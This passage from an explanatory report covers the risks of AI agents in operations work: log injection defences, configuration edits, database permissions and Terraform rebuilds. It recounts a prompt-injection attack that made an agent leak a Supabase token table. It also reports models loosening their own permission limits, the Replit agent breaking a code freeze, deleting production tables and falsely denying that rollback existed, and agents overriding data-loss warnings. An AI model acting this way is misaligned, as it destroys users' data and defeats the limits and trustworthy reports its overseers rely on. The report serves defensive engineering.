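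When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield uses the templates to replace each piece of outside text with a label, such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username caused 500 errors. Engineers can read the original entries. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They didn't test an attacker who had adapted to the defence.

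AIOpsShield appeared to impair diagnosis only slightly. On 12 repair tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. But this evidence is weak. The agent failed every run of five tasks with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't show whether it made diagnosis worse. The faults were a wrong network port and a missing database account, and neither depended on what a customer had typed. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the checkout service, the agent would see only a label where the character had been.

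AIOpsShield could also have blocked the original checkout repair. The agent confirmed its diagnosis by taking order numbers from the logs and looking them up in the real orders table. If those numbers came from customers' requests, AIOpsShield would have replaced them with labels that the agent couldn't look up.

Strict types would solve that problem. The logging program could discard any order number that isn't exactly eight digits. The agent could then look up the order, and nobody could fit a false diagnosis into eight digits. This works for numbers, dates and codes, but not for names, comments or search terms.

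AIOpsShield depends on finding every place where outside text can appear, and a new release of the application may add one that has no template. Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that some entries may be too irregular for a template to capture. The defence covers only telemetry, so an attacker could still reach the agent through something else it reads, such as a database row.

### Separating the reader from the actor

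A company can instead let one model read the original logs and another make repairs. The first model can search the logs but can't change anything or send messages. It reports by filling in a form, and an ordinary program rejects any answer that doesn't match the form's format. The repair model receives the completed form but never the logs. The two models need separate credentials.

Suppose the form asks for one of 12 fault types, one of 30 services, a start time and an error count. Apart from the time and the count, the reader can send only 12 × 30 = 360 different reports, none of which can name a new source of software or contain a command. Under Meta's rule, the reader has untrusted input and sensitive data but cannot act. The repair agent has sensitive access and can act, but it receives no free text from outsiders.

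Planted text could still make the reader choose the wrong answer on the form. For example, the reader might blame a healthy service, which the repair agent would then restart. The restart could interrupt sales for a minute, but it wouldn't install the attacker's software. The form should therefore describe the fault and leave the choice of repair to the repair agent, which can also check the report against records that outsiders can't write to, such as the recent release history.

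The form can't record anything its designers didn't anticipate. For example, "Production service connected to a test database" may not have been among the 12 fault types before the checkout failed. In that case, the reader would have to answer "unknown", and an engineer would have to read the logs. The repair agent also can't ask an open-ended question about a detail the form left out.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe two related designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes its plan as a program, so that other software can check how data would move through it before it runs. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that defences based on expected behaviour transfer easily to incident response, where each finding can change the next step. A fixed form has the same difficulty, so separating the reader from the actor is most useful for faults a company has seen before.

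## Editing configuration: small changes with wide effects

Configuration is the set of values that control how a program behaves. Engineers keep these values separate from the code so they can change them without rewriting the program. In the checkout repair, the agent corrected one of them, the address of the orders database. Wrong values in the online shop's other settings could do as much harm.

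| Kind of setting | Example | What one wrong edit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Which database the checkout uses | Connect customers to test data |
| Limit | At most 200 database connections | Turn customers away at busy times |
| Feature switch | New payment page on or off | Release unfinished software to everyone |
| Access rule | Which accounts can read the backups | Expose customers' records |
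| Deployment step | Run the tests, then release | Release untested code |

### When an edit takes effect

Large companies often keep shared settings in one place and copy each change to every machine that uses them, so a one-line edit can reach all of them at once. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, has data centres in hundreds of cities. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a changed setting reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds. New software went out in stages, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, and the company could reverse it at any stage. Settings skipped those stages because some changes are urgent, such as a new blocking rule for a website under attack.

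Other programs read their configuration only when they start. A wrong edit then has no effect until the next restart, which may come weeks later for an unrelated reason, and engineers may blame the restart. An agent that edits the file and then tests the service will find it healthy, because the service is still using the old value. An agent can also fix the running program but not the file, so the next restart undoes the repair. In *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether a repair worked but 80.9% of checks on whether it would last.

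Some wrong edits happen because the agent doesn't check the system it is changing. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) attributes 134 of the coding-agent incidents it studied, or 24.5%, to misconfigured tools and interfaces. In those incidents, the agents had relied on what they learned in training.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

In November 2025, a change to database permissions brought down much of Cloudflare's network. No AI agent was involved, but the outage shows how an effect can spread from one domain to another while each step looks valid. The company's own account is Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025).

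Cloudflare scores web requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. The scoring model uses a file that lists the traits, or features, it considers. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new version of this file, and Cloudflare copied it to every machine on its network. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that handled traffic had room for 200.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to the database's permissions. Users already had indirect access to a set of underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit. The engineers wanted the database to check permissions and limits for each user separately, in the spirit of least privilege. But when a user listed the available columns, the results now also included those of the underlying tables. The query that generated the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without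 specifying the database. It now returned duplicates, and the file grew past 200 features. The traffic software had no code to handle that error, so it crashed.

| Step | Domain | Why it looked valid |
|---|---|---|
| Make the access explicit | Databases | Users already had the access indirectly |
| List the columns | Databases | The query ran normally and its results were accurate |
| Copy the file to every machine | Infrastructure | The same process ran every few minutes |
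| Load the file | Backend code | The limit was more than three times the usual number |

An engineer who checked the database after the change would have found it working as intended. A map of credentials wouldn't have helped predict the outage either, because the change could crash the traffic servers without anyone logging in to them. To find the blast radius of an edit, an engineer also has to trace which files and programs depend on what's being edited.

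The fault was hard to diagnose. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to fail. A repair agent that restarted a service just before a good file arrived could easily have concluded that the restart had worked.

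Some customers were on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked likely bots then turned away real visitors.

Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had restored an earlier version across the network by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare later concluded that hardly any customers would have noticed if the software had fallen back on safe default values, or had let traffic through when the bot scoring failed.

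### Indirect authority

An agent has indirect authority when it can make something else act with permissions the agent doesn't have. Anyone who can edit a deployment pipeline or a scheduled job can use the permissions of whatever the pipeline or job runs, and anyone who can edit an access policy can obtain any permission the policy can grant. The holiday-cottage company could encounter all three forms of indirect authority.

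Suppose an agent doesn't have permission to read customer records but can edit the policy that lists who does. If it adds its own account to the list, it can read the records.

A deployment pipeline is the series of automatic steps that tests new code and releases it. The cottage company's pipeline uses a cloud token with permission to replace production servers. In the earlier example, the agent found this token in a release script. Suppose the company has since moved it to a locked store that only the pipeline can open. The agent can no longer copy the token, but it can still use it by adding a command to the pipeline's steps, which the pipeline will run with the token.

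The company also has a nightly job that uses a database administrator's account to delete draft bookings more than 30 days old. The agent has no database password, but it can edit the job's settings. If it changes the age limit from 30 days to 0, the job will delete every draft that night, perhaps hours after the agent's session has ended.

A scheduled job caused a similar accident at Cloudflare, which Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. Engineers had automated the removal of internet address blocks that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new task should have requested only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the value of that filter empty, so the receiving system returned every block. The task worked through them gradually, so it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. The code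 had passed review and testing two weeks earlier, but the tests covered removals that a customer requested, not a task that ran on its own.

Pipelines pose another problem because they also run the checks on new code. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, note that when a change edits the steps that test it, passing those tests is not independent evidence that the change is safe. They studied agent-written changes that popular open-source projects accepted in the summer of 2025. About 4.5% of these changes altered both application code and infrastructure files. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of those mixed changes were accepted without review by anyone other than the author. The figures come from public projects and older agents, so they may not describe a company's practice today.

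Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that automated builds and tests succeeded about as often when an agent had edited the pipeline (75.59%) as when it hadn't (74.87%). This suggests that agents don't often break pipelines, but it is weaker evidence that their edits are safe, because removing a failing test also makes a build succeed.

To include these routes in the map of an agent's reach, an engineer should find the programs that run or take rules from files the agent can write to, and add those programs' permissions.

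### The agent's own settings

An agent's own configuration typically lists the folders it can write to, the commands it can run without asking, and the outside tools it can connect to. An agent that can edit these settings can remove its own limits, so it must not have write access to them.

An ordinary request can lead an agent to loosen its own limits. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, gave models a tool for changing their own configuration, then made requests that might lead them to do this. With no safeguard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna loosened its limits on 25 of 72 requests. In a smaller test, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 8 of 11. Half of the requests named the change. The others described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and loosening a limit was the quickest way to achieve it. The models were doing what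 the user had literally asked, and showed no sign of seeking wider permissions for their own sake.

Written prohibitions only partly worked. When the instructions listed the protected settings by name, GPT-5.6 Luna refused every request that used those names but loosened its limits on 10 of 36 requests that described a goal instead. Instructions that described the forbidden effects were weaker against requests that named the settings. With both kinds of instruction, the model still loosened its limits on 4 of 36 requests.

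Hossain and Mahmud then built a check into the configuration tool. In 167 test cases, the models attempted a protected change 65 times, and the tool blocked every attempt. But the check covers only that tool, and an agent with a shell could edit the file directly. The settings are safer stored where the agent's account has no write permission.

Coding products provide some of this protection. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a standard profile that makes Codex's settings folder read-only unless the user overrides it. Claude Code asks before it writes to its own settings folder, but Anthropic warns that one mode skips this prompt along with the others. A company can also manage Claude Code through central settings, which Anthropic says users and projects can't override.

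An agent may also pick up settings from a code repository, which can include files that name programs to run or tools to allow. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends that such files grant nothing until a person decides to trust them. Otherwise, a stranger could set an agent's permissions by publishing a repository for it to open.

### Proposing a change instead of making it

The main defence is to separate writing a change from applying it. The agent proposes the change as text, and automatic checks examine it. A deployment system with its own identity then applies it to a few machines, continues to the rest if those stay healthy, and restores the old version if they don't.

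The form in which a model proposes a configuration change affects how reliably the change is made. Davineni (2026), in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, gave models the correct change and tested how reliably they could write it into a configuration file. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the whole file correctly in 97.6% of runs, but on 6 of 83 tasks it succeeded in some runs and corrupted the file in others. When it wrote only the lines to change, a strict editing tool rejected nearly all of its edits. More tolerant settings accepted most of them but misapplied 14% to 20% of those without reporting an error.

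Davineni's solution has the model name the resource, the field and the new value, while ordinary code changes only that value. The code stops if it can't identify the field with certainty. This method made every edit correctly, though about 80 of the 83 tasks used the same file. It also can't determine whether the new value is right.

The automatic checks can confirm that the file is readable and each value is within an allowed range. They can also enforce a company's own rules, such as a ban on production services using test databases, which would have prevented the checkout fault. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) describes agents that test their edits with a formal verifier, a program that works out how a change would affect the whole network before anyone applies it. The agent shouldn't be able to change the checks unsupervised. Soualhi and Suleiman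 recommend requiring human review for any change to the folders that contain pipelines or infrastructure settings.

The deployment system has its own credential, so the agent doesn't need permission to write to production. If it has that permission anyway, it can bypass the deployment process. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, report a similar bypass by engineers at the Microsoft service of that name, which delivers websites and applications to users around the world. The service's protection system had blocked a faulty configuration in October 2025, but a manual cleanup bypassed the system and let the fault spread, mainly in Europe and Africa.

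If the first stage covers 1% of machines, a change that breaks them affects roughly 1% of requests. The deployment system compares those machines with unchanged ones over the same period, so a busy hour, which affects both groups, isn't mistaken for a fault. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes checks of this kind on every code and configuration change to Meta's production systems. False alarms were a persistent problem because engineers learned to ignore checks that often raised them. A year of improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

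A very small first stage can also miss a real fault. If one request in 1,000 normally fails and the first machines handle 500 requests, the expected number of failures is 0.5. A change that doubled the error rate would raise the expected number to 1, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Cloudflare now applies most of its internal configuration changes in stages, and its traffic software keeps the old bot file if it can't read a new one. The company expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it.

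Staged rollout takes time, and the delay can do harm during an incident. Azure Front Door's configuration changes used to reach the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes and took about 45 after Microsoft added safeguards. But hurrying is also risky. In December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and the change cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

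### Errors that pass every check

Some faults appear only after the health checks have finished. On October 29, 2025, Azure Front Door's servers loaded a faulty configuration and reported success at every stage. The servers crashed later, while clearing away the old configuration, according to Tiwari and colleagues. By then the faulty version had spread worldwide and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for rollback. InfoQ (2025) reports that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours. Microsoft has since made the servers finish all their processing before they report success, and engineers can now return to any earlier saved version.

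Other faults appear only under conditions that don't occur during the rollout. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on an outage that June. Google had released new code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and triggered the fault.

A change can also be unsafe while it is under way, even if the end result is correct, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out. Suppose the online shop replaces its database password. Any server that still has the old password will fail until its own update arrives. Checking the final files would not catch this problem, because the new password and the updated service settings can both be correct.

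Health checks are weakest against a change that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. If an agent gives every employee access to the backups, no error rate will rise. The weakened security settings in Pasquini and colleagues' tests could also pass, as could a connection string that points to the wrong database. Catching these errors requires a specific rule against them or a reviewer who knows what the change is for.

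Even when a check catches an error, rollback restores only the configuration. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback doesn't reverse permanent effects elsewhere. If the cottage company's nightly job ran once with the limit set to 0, changing the limit back to 30 would protect future drafts but wouldn't recover the deleted ones.

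## Querying databases: from reading a table to losing it

Engineers can restore an old setting from a code repository, but a customer's order may exist only in the production database. In the checkout repair, the agent looked up a few order numbers in that database and changed nothing. It could have deleted those orders if its database account had permission to do so.

### Five levels of permission

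A relational database stores records in tables, with a row for each record and a column for each kind of detail. Programs read and change the tables by sending commands in a language called SQL. Each program logs in under an account, or role, that has its own permissions.

| Permission | Example at the cottage company | What one mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read selected rows | See one guest's bookings | Disclose that guest's records |
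| Read all rows | Search every booking | Disclose the whole table |
| Change rows | Correct an arrival date | Overwrite or delete every booking |
| Change the structure | Add a column for phone numbers | Remove a table and everything in it |
| Administer | Create roles and grant permissions | All of the above, in every table |

Real databases divide these levels more finely. *Row Security Policies*, a section of the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, gives an example in which ordinary users can read everyone's name and phone number but not the column of scrambled passwords. Reading, adding, updating and deleting are separate permissions. The right to restructure or remove a table belongs to its owner. Many companies use one account to run an application and to restructure its tables, so any person or agent using the application's everyday password can also remove those tables.

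Tools that connect agents to databases usually request more permission than they need. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers, which are programs that pass an agent's requests on to a database. It sorted permissions into three classes (read, write and administer) and compared each server's setup instructions with its code. In 81.5% of cases, the instructions specified a higher class than the code required. Forty-seven servers requested unrestricted access, though 31 of those only read and added rows. One recommended a "superuser" account, which has full permissions, for a tool that read three tables describing the database.

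The comparison leaves out commands that are built only while the server is running. A server that passes on whatever SQL the agent writes may use more permissions than its code shows, so the 81.5% figure could be somewhat too high.

### Rules for individual rows, and the key that skips them

A row-level rule is a test that the database applies to each row before it evaluates the user's query. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, a table of client accounts has a column naming each account's manager, and the rule requires that name to match the logged-in role. A manager who asks for all the accounts then gets only their own. If the table's owner turns on row security without writing any rule, ordinary users see no rows at all.

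The database usually doesn't report that it has hidden rows. When a user in another of the manual's examples tries to rename the administrator, the database reports only that it updated zero rows. This could mislead a repair agent, because orders that its role can't see look the same as orders that somebody deleted. PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error whenever a rule would hide rows. The manual suggests it for backups, but it would also suit a diagnosing agent.

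Row-level rules never apply to superusers or to roles with a special bypass attribute, and they normally don't apply to a table's owner. They also don't apply to the command that empties a whole table at once, although that command requires its own permission.

Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, gives its customers a service key whose role bypasses every row-level access rule. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security company General Analysis demonstrated on an agent holding that key. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains planted instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the outsider who filed the ticket can read the tokens there.

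The agent was a confused deputy, because it used its own permissions to read the private table for an outsider whose account couldn't. A single tool also gave the agent all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

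A read-only connection would have blocked this attack, because the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. But the agent would still have read both the planted text and the tokens, and could have sent the tokens out through another tool. Supabase therefore advises against ever connecting an agent directly to production data, and recommends a development database or anonymised records instead. This causes little difficulty when the agent is writing new software. But the checkout agent confirmed its diagnosis by finding real orders in the production table, and anonymised records might not have contained them.

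### How ordinary commands destroy data

Data can be lost without an outsider's involvement. Suppose the cottage company asks an agent to delete booking 4127. The SQL command names the table and a condition, that the booking number must be 4127. If the agent leaves out the condition, the command is still valid and deletes every booking. The database allows this because the permission to delete one booking also lets the agent delete all of them.

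A deletion can also spread through links between tables. Each booking refers to a cottage, and each payment and review refers to a booking. The company may have set these links to "cascade", so that deleting a record also deletes whatever refers to it. This keeps the database free of payments for bookings that no longer exist. If a cottage has had 300 bookings, each with one payment and one review, deleting it removes 1 + 300 + 300 + 300 = 901 rows, but PostgreSQL reports only the cottage's row as deleted. PostgreSQL also runs the cascade with the permissions of the linked tables' owners, so a role with no permission to delete payments can still cause their deletion.

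Changing a database's structure carries similar risks. Companies usually make these changes with scripts called migrations, which they normally run in the same order on their development, staging and production databases. In SQLite, a small database that many applications include, some changes require the migration to copy a table, remove the old version and rename the new one. If cascading deletes are active, removing the old version also deletes the rows in other tables that refer to it. The copied table keeps its data, but the linked tables are left empty with their columns intact.

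Any of these commands does more damage when it runs on the wrong database. A program often takes its database address and password from a ".env" settings file, and a stray copy can point to production. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces one loss to an agent that picked up production credentials this way. The agent's notes show that it assumed its operation was read-only. The application kept running, and 72 seconds later it created its first new user record in the empty database. A returning customer got a new account, so a health check that counted errors might have missed the loss.

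Some development tools don't use a script. Their "push" command compares the database with the structure described in the code and changes the database to match, deleting whatever doesn't fit. This is convenient on a developer's own machine, where the data is usually disposable.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, used it for nine days in July 2025 to build an application. According to SaaStr, the preview and live versions shared a database, which Lemkin had not expected.

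Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was allowed to change the software. The project's instruction file contained the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that at 4:26 a.m. the agent received empty query results, ran a push command and deleted every table. The lost data covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

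The freeze existed only as text that the agent read. It did not change the agent's database access, so the database carried out the command. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on July 20, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

The reason the agent ran the command is less certain. The explanation that it "panicked" comes from its own replies to Lemkin's questions, which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes at length. A model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without reliable access to the cause. In the same replies, the agent said the deletion had destroyed months of work, which is hard to reconcile with a project nine days old.

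The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. Neither statement was true. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's beginner's guide already said rollback included database changes, and Neon, whose database technology Replit used, had described checkpoints that saved code and data together. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on recovery, so the statement may have been a guess presented as fact. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim because he knows what these models are like.

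Tianzhou puts the loss at about 100 hours of work, with no lost revenue because the application wasn't yet in commercial use. A live business would also have had to work out which orders arrived between the checkpoint and the deletion.

Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes. Development and production would have separate databases, with the agent confined to development by default. Restoring an earlier state would take one click, and the agent would be able to read the documentation. Replit also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

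According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads production data through a separate read-only copy. This stricter arrangement would have stopped the command that deleted Lemkin's tables. But when a user publishes a new version of an application, Replit updates the structure of the production database to match any changes the agent made in development. It first warns of changes that could remove data, lets the user try the application on a copy of production with the changes applied, and waits for approval. A user who approves too hastily can still lose records. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the old column with its data.

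### Error messages that name their own override

Prisma makes database management software, including several of the commands behind recent losses. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that the tools are more at fault than the agents. Madden leads engineering on the product, and the article promotes Prisma 8, a new version meant to prevent such accidents. Prisma therefore has a commercial reason to blame older designs, though many of the designs Madden criticises are Prisma's own.

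When a command would destroy data and no person is at the keyboard to confirm it, older tools stop and print an error message explaining how to proceed. One such message is "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An engineer may take this as a reason to stop and think, but an agent whose task is to make the command succeed can treat it as the next step. Older versions of Prisma also suggested a full reset, which wipes the database, whenever the database was in a state they couldn't handle.

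Madden attributes the loss of 87 tables to this pattern. A user had asked an agent to change one field, the ".env" file pointed to production, and the agent overrode the warning. Prisma's evidence is a user's report to the developers of Claude Code, so the details come from one person's account.

Prisma had already tried to make its warnings harder to ignore. Since 2025 it has detected common coding agents and refused to reset a database for them until the user consents. In July 2026 it extended this check to the push command when run with the data-loss flag (Prisma, 2026). But the agent reports the user's consent by setting a value that Prisma reads, so the check makes an accidental reset less likely but depends on the agent having asked the user.

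It also covers only the commands its designers thought of. On July 28, 2026, a Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing the structure of a personal project's Supabase-hosted database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), it ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a structure. For this comparison, the older version of Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable database that it wipes and rebuilds by replaying all past migrations. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to production, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

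The agent got no warning because the tool is supposed to wipe the shadow database. People make the same mistake. *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, a request for help on a hosting company's forum, describes users passing their own production address as the shadow database. All 37 tables remained and all 44 migrations were marked as complete, but every table was empty.

These cases support Madden's criticism of the tools, but they don't excuse how the users set up their agents. The agent in the July accident had a credential that could delete production tables. With a narrower credential, the same wrong address would have produced an error.

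### Read-only access and its gaps

A read-only role is the simplest protection against loss. It would have stopped the push command at Replit and the shadow-database wipe, whatever the agent intended. A read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts only queries, also keeps a slow query from delaying customers. A deletion in the original reaches the replica moments later, so the replica isn't a backup. Neither a read-only role nor a replica protects private data from an agent that can send it elsewhere.

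The restriction is dependable only if the database's permissions enforce it. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions into SQL, instead blocks nine kinds of statement, including insert, delete and drop, before they run. In PostgreSQL, a query that looks like a read can call a stored function that deletes rows, and a filter that checks only the statement itself would let it through. A read-only role would normally stop the deletion, unless the function's owner has set it to run with the owner's permissions. The map of an agent's indirect authority should include functions set up this way.

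Roles also fail when several programs share one. If a reporting tool and a maintenance tool log in under the same account, the database treats them as one user and must allow each everything that either needs. To address this, Ma and colleagues built a system in which the operating system identifies the program sending a command, and a check outside the program compares the command with that program's preset limit. In their demonstration, misleading text led a reporting server with administrator credentials to remove a table of users' names and email addresses. With a read-only limit on that server, the check stopped the command before it reached the database.

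The check added an average of 28 microseconds to each query and cut median query throughput by 13.6%. It applies when the MCP server runs on the same machine as the database. It distinguishes only reading, writing and administering, so a server limited to reading could still read a table of tokens. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that separate accounts with minimal permissions remain a strong alternative, but many existing servers don't use them.

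### Transactions and row limits

When an agent has to change data, a transaction can catch certain mistakes. A transaction groups commands so that none takes permanent effect until the program commits them. Before that, the program can cancel the whole group. If an agent declares that it will delete one booking, for example, a separate program could run the deletion in a transaction, count the deleted rows and commit only if the count is one. If the agent left out the condition that selects that booking, the command would delete every booking in the table, and the program would cancel the deletion.

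The program would also have to count the rows deleted from linked tables. Removing the cottage with 300 bookings deletes 901 rows but would pass a check on the number PostgreSQL reports. It also matters who commits the deletion, because an agent that wrongly believes it is working on a test copy will commit as readily as if it were.

A program can't cancel a transaction after committing it, so *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes transactions as offering limited rollback. Databases also differ in what they let a program cancel. PostgreSQL can undo the removal of a table inside a transaction, while MySQL commits automatically when it changes a table's structure. Holding a transaction open for an hour while an engineer considers it is also a problem, because the rows involved stay locked and customers' orders may have to wait.

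In Prisma 8, a company can stop any query that returns more than 10,000 rows or runs for more than a second. These limits protect the live service from oversized queries and slow down bulk copying, but an agent could still read 50,000 customer records in five queries. A row limit might not have protected the private table in the Supabase demonstration, which may have held only a handful of tokens. Capping the rows a query returns also doesn't limit how many it can delete.

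Prisma 8 can separately refuse any deletion that has no condition. That catches the booking mistake, but a deletion whose condition matches every row, such as a booking number greater than zero, would presumably still run.

### Copies for agents to work on

An agent can also make its changes on a branch, a copy of the database that shares storage with the original. *BranchBench* (2026) explains that a branch in Neon starts at a chosen point in the database's record of changes and shares its parent's stored pages. Neon stores a separate version of a page only when something changes it, a method known as copy-on-write. An agent that alters 1 gigabyte of a 500-gigabyte database therefore needs roughly 1 extra gigabyte, and the original stays unchanged.

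Agents use such copies heavily. At Neon, they created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). These figures don't measure how many losses the branches prevented. Agents may also come to need more branches than the technology can support. *Agentic Data Environments* gives the example of an agent that tunes a database by trying one change after another on fresh branches, and predicts that some search methods will need hundreds or thousands of them.

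A branch of a production database contains the same customer records, so it doesn't protect them from disclosure unless the company masks them first. A change that works on the branch must then be repeated on production, usually as a migration, because replacing production with the branch would lose the orders customers have placed in the meantime. The agent also needs a credential that opens only the branch. If its credential can delete the whole database through the hosting company, as at PocketOS, permissions inside the database can't prevent that.

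### Migrations that check where they are

Prisma 8 addresses that last step. Each database has a marker recording the version of its structure, and each migration specifies the version it starts from and the one it produces. If the marker doesn't match the starting version, the migration won't run. Prisma 8 also checks the database before and after each operation. Before adding a phone-number column, for example, it confirms that the column doesn't exist, and afterward it confirms that the column does. Prisma 8 works out migrations by comparing two descriptions of the structure, without connecting to any database, so it needs no shadow database and has no reset command.

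The version check can let a migration run on the wrong database, although Madden claims that a wrong address will always lead to a refusal. Suppose the cottage company's development and production databases are both at version 41, as they might well be just after a release. An agent writes a migration to version 42 and means to try it in development, but its settings point to production. The marker matches, so the migration runs. The damage is limited to what that migration changes, which is an improvement on a tool that wipes everything. To catch the mistake, the database would need to record its environment as well as its version.

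When no person is present, Prisma's update command refuses to destroy data and lists exactly what would be lost. A flag can still override this by accepting the operations on that list, whereas the old flag accepted whatever might happen. But an agent that adds the flag on its first attempt never sees the list. Madden's further safeguard is that the tool can only change the database to match the description in the code, so an agent would have to remove a table from the description before the tool would drop it. This helps if somebody reviews the description before the update runs, but in an unattended session the agent may edit the description and run the update within a minute.

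Madden also concedes that no such tool can restrain a program that has the production password, because the program can open its own connection and send any command the password permits. Prisma plans to address this with a service that keeps the password and runs migrations on request. Users could ask the service to test a migration on a copy of production, and it would back up the production database immediately before migrating it.

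## Rebuilding environments: when deletion is used as a repair

The checkout repair ended by rebuilding the service, which deleted its old running copies. Nobody lost anything, because those copies contained only software and settings, which the shop also keeps in its code repository. The orders were in a database that the rebuild didn't touch.

Engineers often prefer replacing a server to repairing it. Over a year, a server collects small changes that nobody fully remembers. Replacing it with a new one built from the repository removes those changes, so it can fix a fault that nobody has found. If the new server fails too, engineers can delete it and try again. The method also suits agents, because it can restore a service without a correct diagnosis. Its main drawback is that it destroys evidence, such as logs that existed only on the old server.

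The same method destroys data when the deleted resource holds the only copy. A company's files can describe a database's name, size and access rules, but they don't contain the rows customers have added since it was created, so deleting and recreating the database produces a working but empty one.

| Part of the cottage company's system | What a rebuild restores | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Software and settings | Logs stored only on that server |
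| Queue of outgoing emails | An empty queue | Emails not yet sent |
| Bookings database | An empty database | Every booking |
| Storage volume (a virtual disk) | An empty disk | Its files, and any backups on it |

An environment such as staging or production contains all of these. Rebuilding it is safe for what is in the first row and disastrous for what is in the third, so someone has to separate them beforehand.

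### How Terraform decides what to delete

Many companies rebuild environments with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool. Terraform is declarative, so engineers describe the infrastructure they want and the tool works out the steps. It keeps a record, called the state, of the infrastructure it manages.

Terraform needs the record to connect a name in the description, such as "bookings", with the identifier that the cloud provider gave the real database. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes used labels on the cloud resources instead. The company abandoned this because some resources can't carry labels.

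When an engineer asks for a change, Terraform compares the description with the record. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* lists what it does next:

| In the description? | In the record? | What Terraform does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Creates the resource |
| No | Yes | Destroys the resource |
| Yes, with a changed setting | Yes | Updates the resource in place |
| Yes, with a changed setting that the provider can't update | Yes | Destroys the resource and creates a new one |

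Two of these rules can surprise an engineer or an agent. Removing a few lines from a file is an instruction to delete whatever they described. Editing a single setting can replace an entire database if the cloud provider can't change that setting on an existing database.

Suppose the cottage company's description contains a web server called "site" and a database called "bookings". An agent tidying the files renames the database "reservations". It doesn't mean to change the database itself, but Terraform now finds a new name with no record and an old record with no description. The plan, shortened, would look like this:

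```
# aws_db_instance.bookings will be destroyed
# (because aws_db_instance.bookings is not in configuration)

# aws_db_instance.reservations will be created

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

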